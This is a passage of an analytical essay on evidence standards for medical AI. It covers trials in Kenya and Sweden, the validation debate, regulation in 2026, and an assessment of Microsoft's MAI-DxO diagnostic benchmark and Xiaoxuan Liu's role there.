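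Enrolling the patients in Kenya took only 12 weeks, from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The journal received the paper that December and accepted it in June 2026. More than ten of the 13 months between enrolling the first patient and acceptance came after enrolment had ended, so quicker analysis and review would have saved more time than dropping the control group. By June 2026, much stronger models than GPT-4o were available. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result applies to one version at one time. The finding that officers often disregard valid alerts should stay relevant for longer, since it concerns people as much as software.

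### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The complaint about speed is stronger in cancer screening, where the outcomes that matter take years to appear. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

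The radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. The trial team published early results in 2023, when they had data on the first 80,000 women.

Those results did not show whether finding more cancers benefited the women screened, because some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, after a woman has been told that her mammogram was clear. In January 2026, the trial team reported in *The Lancet* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity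 was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Testing the software on old mammograms would have let researchers estimate how many known cancers it would flag, but not how radiologists would respond to its marks or whether fewer women would later be found to have a cancer that screening had missed. The trial took almost five years from the first enrolment to answer those questions, and it has still not shown whether fewer women die.

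Five years is a long time to withhold something that works, but a screening service could reasonably have started using the software in 2023 while continuing to count interval cancers. The results published that year, little more than two years after the trial began, already showed that radiologists could do far less reading without finding fewer cancers. In screening, at least, trials and early adoption conflict less than either side tends to suggest.

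### Local validation instead of external validation

A third group of critics wants more testing, repeated at each hospital that uses a model. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues object to treating external validation as the final test of a model. They argue that researchers often choose the outside dataset because it is available, and that a good score at one or two hospitals is weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next. If a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, because hospitals in those cities treat patients and record data so differently.

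*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) uses a hypothetical case to explain how such a failure can happen. Hospital A builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection, and a prospective study there shows that it helps staff to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts the model and gets poor results. The model had come to rely, unnoticed, on hospital A's policy of restricting antibiotics, and hospital B has no such policy. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to give up a model that works there. They think that demanding one model for every hospital can produce a model that is mediocre everywhere.

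Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model before using it, first on its own past records and then in "silent mode", where the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. Staff compare the model's predictions with what happens. The hospital can then adjust the model, and would repeat the tests as patients and practices change.

Most of this fits what Liu has asked for. The audit she and her co-authors proposed in 2022 included testing a tool on a hospital's own cases, before and after the tool entered care. Futoma and colleagues still require any system used on patients to perform well prospectively at the hospital that uses it. They also accept that broad generalisation may be feasible for some imaging tools, the kind of AI that Liu reviewed in 2019.

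The main disagreement is over whether external validation should be replaced. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, agree with Youssef and colleagues that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a model is never validated once and for all. But they conclude that researchers should do more validation studies of promising models and spend less effort inventing new ones. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, still advise testing a model outside the hospital system where it was developed, along with planned subgroup analyses and a locked version of the model.

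Van Calster's position is stronger because external studies at several sites can weed out bad tools before every hospital has to test them itself. Local tests can then look for problems peculiar to each site. Suppose a hospital tests a screening tool on its own patients, 1 in 100 of whom has the disease. It must screen about 5,000 people to find 50 who are ill. If the tool flags 44 of the 50, its sensitivity is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 94%. A small hospital could take a year to do this and still not know whether the tool was good enough, and it would have to start again when the developer changed the model.

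Local validation can't replace a trial either. Youssef and colleagues say local validation can assess whether a model is useful in practice. Running the model in silent mode can't show this, because no clinician acts on the output. Once clinicians see the output, the hospital needs a comparison group to learn whether patients are better off.

Futoma and colleagues point out that trial results, too, may not carry over to the next hospital. In Kenya, the estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is encouraging. However, the estimates for individual clinics were very imprecise, and all 16 clinics belonged to one company and used the same record system.

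### Regulators in 2026

Kenya's medical device regulator did not require the trial because it decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. British regulators spent the year working out what to require. In September 2025, Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an advisory commission to propose new rules, according to its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. Denniston, who led the 2019 review with Liu, chaired the commission. Its members included experts from Microsoft and Google, according to Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*.

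The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls are not a representative sample, but few of these respondents seem to have wanted the rules to stay the same.

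The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It proposed introducing new AI tools into care in stages, monitoring them continuously, and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October.

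A staged rollout partly satisfies both sides, because patients at the first sites get the tool early and regulators can stop it before it reaches the rest. If the MHRA chose the first sites by lot, it could compare them with the sites still waiting and get something close to a randomised trial. But if a developer only has to show that nothing has gone visibly wrong to move to the next stage, the scheme will catch the fivefold rise in complications in Kohane's example and miss most smaller harms. Denniston's role suggests that people who share Liu's views on evidence can accept early use under supervision, though the recommendations are the commission's, not Liu's.

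The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device, so Goldberg went too far in saying on the podcast that the United States has no standing regulation of AI in medicine. Most of these products reach the market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which rarely takes a randomised trial. The FDA also lets makers agree on a plan for future updates in advance, so they don't have to apply again for each one. This partly answers the complaint that software changes faster than regulators can review it.

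In January 2026, the FDA widened the range of decision-support software it does not intend to regulate as a device, provided clinicians can check the basis for the advice. The hospital buying such software largely decides what evidence is required before use.

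## How does the argument fare in Liu's work at Microsoft?

A hospital that has to judge such software itself depends on what the developer chose to test and publish. Liu now works for a developer, as Health Research Lead at Microsoft AI, a division that also makes consumer products such as the Copilot assistant. She has kept her post at Birmingham. Her Microsoft title appears in King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), the post that introduced Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO.

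Liu had a part in that system, though the record doesn't show how large. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of tests. Liu is the seventh of the paper's fifteen authors, all at Microsoft AI, and the first six share equal credit. Microsoft published a second round in *Science* in October 2026. Dominic King, who runs the health unit, and Harsha Nori spoke for the company in a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The results of the second round are best credited to Microsoft rather than to Liu.

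### How the benchmark and the system work

Many tests of medical AI give the model a complete summary of the patient and ask for an answer. Nori and colleagues wanted to test the work that comes before the summary, so they made interactive versions of 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The journal published these cases between 2017 and 2025 and chose them for their difficulty and teaching value. In each one, a doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis.

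A separate language model holds the case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. For example, the player must name a particular blood count, because "blood work" is too vague. If the player orders a test that the patient never had, the model generates a plausible result. Early versions replied "not available", from which players could infer that they were on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the model's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

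A round of questions is charged as a $300 doctor's visit, and software prices each test using a large American health system's 2023 price list. A player who orders every available scan may therefore get the right answer but will run up a large bill.

At the end, OpenAI's o3 model compares the diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same. The best version of MAI-DxO in 2025 also ran on o3, so o3 was in effect grading its own diagnoses. But Microsoft's doctors graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on only five, mostly because they found it too strict, so the self-grading probably didn't inflate the score by much.

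MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The panel debates, then asks a question, orders a test or gives its diagnosis.

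DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, retells one of its examples. A patient had weak legs, months of falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, investigated nerve disorders and gave a vague explanation with several causes. The panel identified the patient's stomach bypass and low fruit intake and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. The case illustrates what the panel is for, but because Microsoft picked it, it can't show how often the panel helps.

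### The two rounds of results

In 2025, the best version of MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases. Twenty-one American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 20% on the 56 most recent cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 83% for the system and 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. The table gives the detailed figures for the NEJM cases, from Nori and colleagues for 2025 and DoNews for 2026.

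| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025: o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025: o3 with MAI-DxO, one panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025: o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026: doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026: GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026: GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
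| 2026: GPT-5 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The system's top score fell slightly between the rounds, but this doesn't mean the system got worse. The researchers reached 85.5% by running several panels on each case and merging their answers, so the 81.9% from a single panel is probably the fairer comparison with 2026.

The panel adds little to the accuracy of the strongest models. It raised o3's score by 3.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and GPT-5's by 4.3 points. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across the models tested in 2025 was 11 points. For o3 and GPT-5, the main benefit was a cheaper work-up. KSL reports that diagnosis also cost less with MAI-DxO than with human doctors. In 2026 the version with a budget did cost less, but the standard version cost about $700 more per case than the doctors with references.

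### Measured against Liu's own criteria

The second round was clearly better than the first by the standards Liu has argued for since 2019, but it still did not meet the hardest of them.

The comparison with doctors became fairer. The 2019 review had criticised studies that withheld clinical information doctors would normally have. In the 2025 study, which Liu co-wrote, doctors could ask anything about the patient but could not use textbooks, search engines or colleagues. Nori and colleagues' practical reason was that the NEJM cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. King and Nori also defended the rule as a fair test of "raw human performance". But doctors don't work that way, and Microsoft's claim that the system was four times as accurate as the doctors depended on the rule.

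In 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system scored 83% on a benchmark of complex cases, while doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The references therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the doctors and the system, which was 2.3 times as accurate as the doctors who had them. If any of those doctors found the published case online, the 36% score overstates their accuracy.

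The doctors still worked alone, and they were not specialists. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) calls this "an important catch". The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays a similar objection from the technology site TechCrunch, that specialists or teams would handle such cases in a hospital. Testing a team on these cases would be hard, because the answer key is usually a diagnosis that a hospital team reached, which makes that team right by definition.

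The test cases also became more realistic in the 2026 round, when Microsoft added 325 emergency patients with more typical cases. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly and doctors 47%. This result is more useful to a hospital, and the doctors scored higher than they had on the NEJM cases, which shows how unusual those cases are. Nobody in the NEJM cases was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. The new cases came from a database of emergency admissions, so most of these patients were presumably ill too, and the rate of false alarms among healthy people is probably still unknown.

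The emergency cases also give the second round a better claim to external validation. The 2025 test was an internal validation in Liu's terms, because all 304 cases came from one journal, NEJM. The developers did follow good practice by keeping the 56 newest cases hidden until they had finished designing the system. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the scores. The emergency records came from elsewhere, so the 2026 round was an external validation if the developers did not use them to tune the system.

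The headline scores are averages over all patients, and the case sets are too small for a good subgroup analysis. A group that made up a tenth of the emergency patients would have only about 32 cases, so a score of 81% for that group would have a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 91%.

박 reports that Microsoft has also promised to give researchers the benchmark's evaluation code and its method for estimating costs. This would partly provide the openness Liu has asked for, since outsiders could then test other systems the same way.

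Neither round supplied prospective evidence or patient outcomes. In both, doctors and AI systems worked through the records of past patients, and no answer could affect anyone's care.

### The planned hospital study

Microsoft plans to move from testing MAI-DxO on records to testing it with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. Patients in the emergency department's waiting room would talk to it directly, and researchers would compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. The task is triage, or deciding who needs care first. Microsoft did not give a start date, according to EconoTimes.

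This would be a prospective study, and in some ways a harder test than the benchmark. The simulated case file gives answers in tidy clinical language, but a frightened patient may ramble or leave out the symptom that matters. Some people in a waiting room also have very little wrong with them, so the researchers could finally count false alarms.

If the doctors never see the system's assessment, the study will have the same limit as "silent mode" testing and can't show whether patients benefit. If the researchers use the doctors' judgement as the answer key, MAI-DxO can equal the doctors but never beat them. To find out who was right, the researchers would have to follow the patients and see which of them turned out to be seriously ill. To find out whether the system improves care, they would need a trial like the one Liu helped to run in Kenya.

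Google has already tried something similar with the same hospital. DoNews describes a feasibility study in which 98 patients discussed their symptoms with Google's AMIE system from home before a clinic visit. A doctor supervised every conversation live.

### Copilot Health

In March 2026 Microsoft launched Copilot Health, a consumer product. MAI-DxO's scores are not evidence that Copilot Health works. King and Nori described MAI-DxO as a research demonstration and wrote that approval for clinical use would come only after safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review. The AI also does a doctor's job in the benchmark, where it can order a scan or a biopsy and read the result, which someone asking about a sore knee at home cannot do.

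Consumers need a tool that recognises when they should see a doctor and doesn't alarm them when they needn't. A benchmark without healthy patients can't measure how often a tool raises false alarms. Even rare mistakes matter at Microsoft's scale. King and Nori counted more than 50 million health-related sessions a day across products such as Bing and Copilot in 2025. If 1 in 10,000 of those sessions wrongly reassured somebody who needed care, there would be more than 5,000 such mistakes a day.

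A month before the launch, Healthcare Brew (2026) quoted a commentator, Barlow, who saw a risk in large technology companies' health tools of "false reassurance by blurring boundaries between contextual information and clinical judgment". For example, an assistant might correctly tell a user with chest pain that their heart rate is normal, and the user might conclude that nothing is wrong. To check for this by Liu's standards, Microsoft would have to follow ordinary users and find out whether they sought care when they needed it, and whether some groups did worse than others.

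Liu leads health research in the division, whose health team began as a consumer project at the end of 2024. Her title doesn't show that she designed Copilot Health or approved its release, and critics of such products fault the companies that sell them.

### Has Liu's position softened?

Liu discussed her work on the podcast *NEJM AI Grand Rounds* in September 2026. According to NEJM AI's summary, *Beyond the Hype*, she described reporting guidelines as tools for transparency rather than prescriptions, and explained why seeing product development from inside industry had changed her understanding of implementation. She expects AI to make medical knowledge easy to obtain, which would leave doctors more time to accompany patients through illness and uncertainty. She hopes AI will also reveal types of disease that current medical categories miss.

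The summary ends with the challenge of preserving rigour "without letting familiar methods prevent medicine from learning something genuinely new". The wording is the journal's, but the concern is reasonable. Suppose an AI system discovers that one disease is really two, which respond to different drugs. A benchmark that compares its answers with the old diagnosis will count the discovery as an error. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, because researchers could treat patients according to the new categories and see whether those patients did better. The warning therefore applies more to accuracy tests than to the trials Liu has long wanted.

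A sceptic might still conclude that Liu has become more lenient since joining a company that would gain from lenient standards. In 2019 she warned about exaggerated claims of good performance. The 2025 paper she co-authored has a section on "superhuman performance" and claims a fourfold advantage over experienced physicians, based on a comparison that handicapped the physicians.

However, her remark about guidelines is poor evidence of a change, because the guidelines she worked on before were never compulsory. While at Microsoft, she also co-authored the Kenyan trial, which could not confirm that a language model helped patients. Nori and colleagues also acknowledged that their own results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of MAI-DxO.

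Her earlier work would also recommend the changes between the two rounds, such as giving the doctors references and adding ordinary cases. This is consistent with her having applied her standards from inside the company, although her colleagues or the reviewers at *Science* could equally have asked for the changes. Overall, her position seems to have changed little, and Microsoft has so far met only her easier demands.

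Liu has a conflict of interest because Microsoft pays her and also built MAI-DxO, designed the benchmark, set the rules for the doctors and announced the results. Research and sales are also moving closer together. In October 2026 Microsoft said it would bring its health scientists and the teams behind products such as Dragon Copilot, an assistant that writes up clinicians' notes, into Microsoft AI, DoNews reports. The podcast's publisher, NEJM Group, gave Microsoft permission to use the cases. These ties are a good reason for hospitals to want a trial run by people with nothing to gain from the result, though they don't make the figures wrong.
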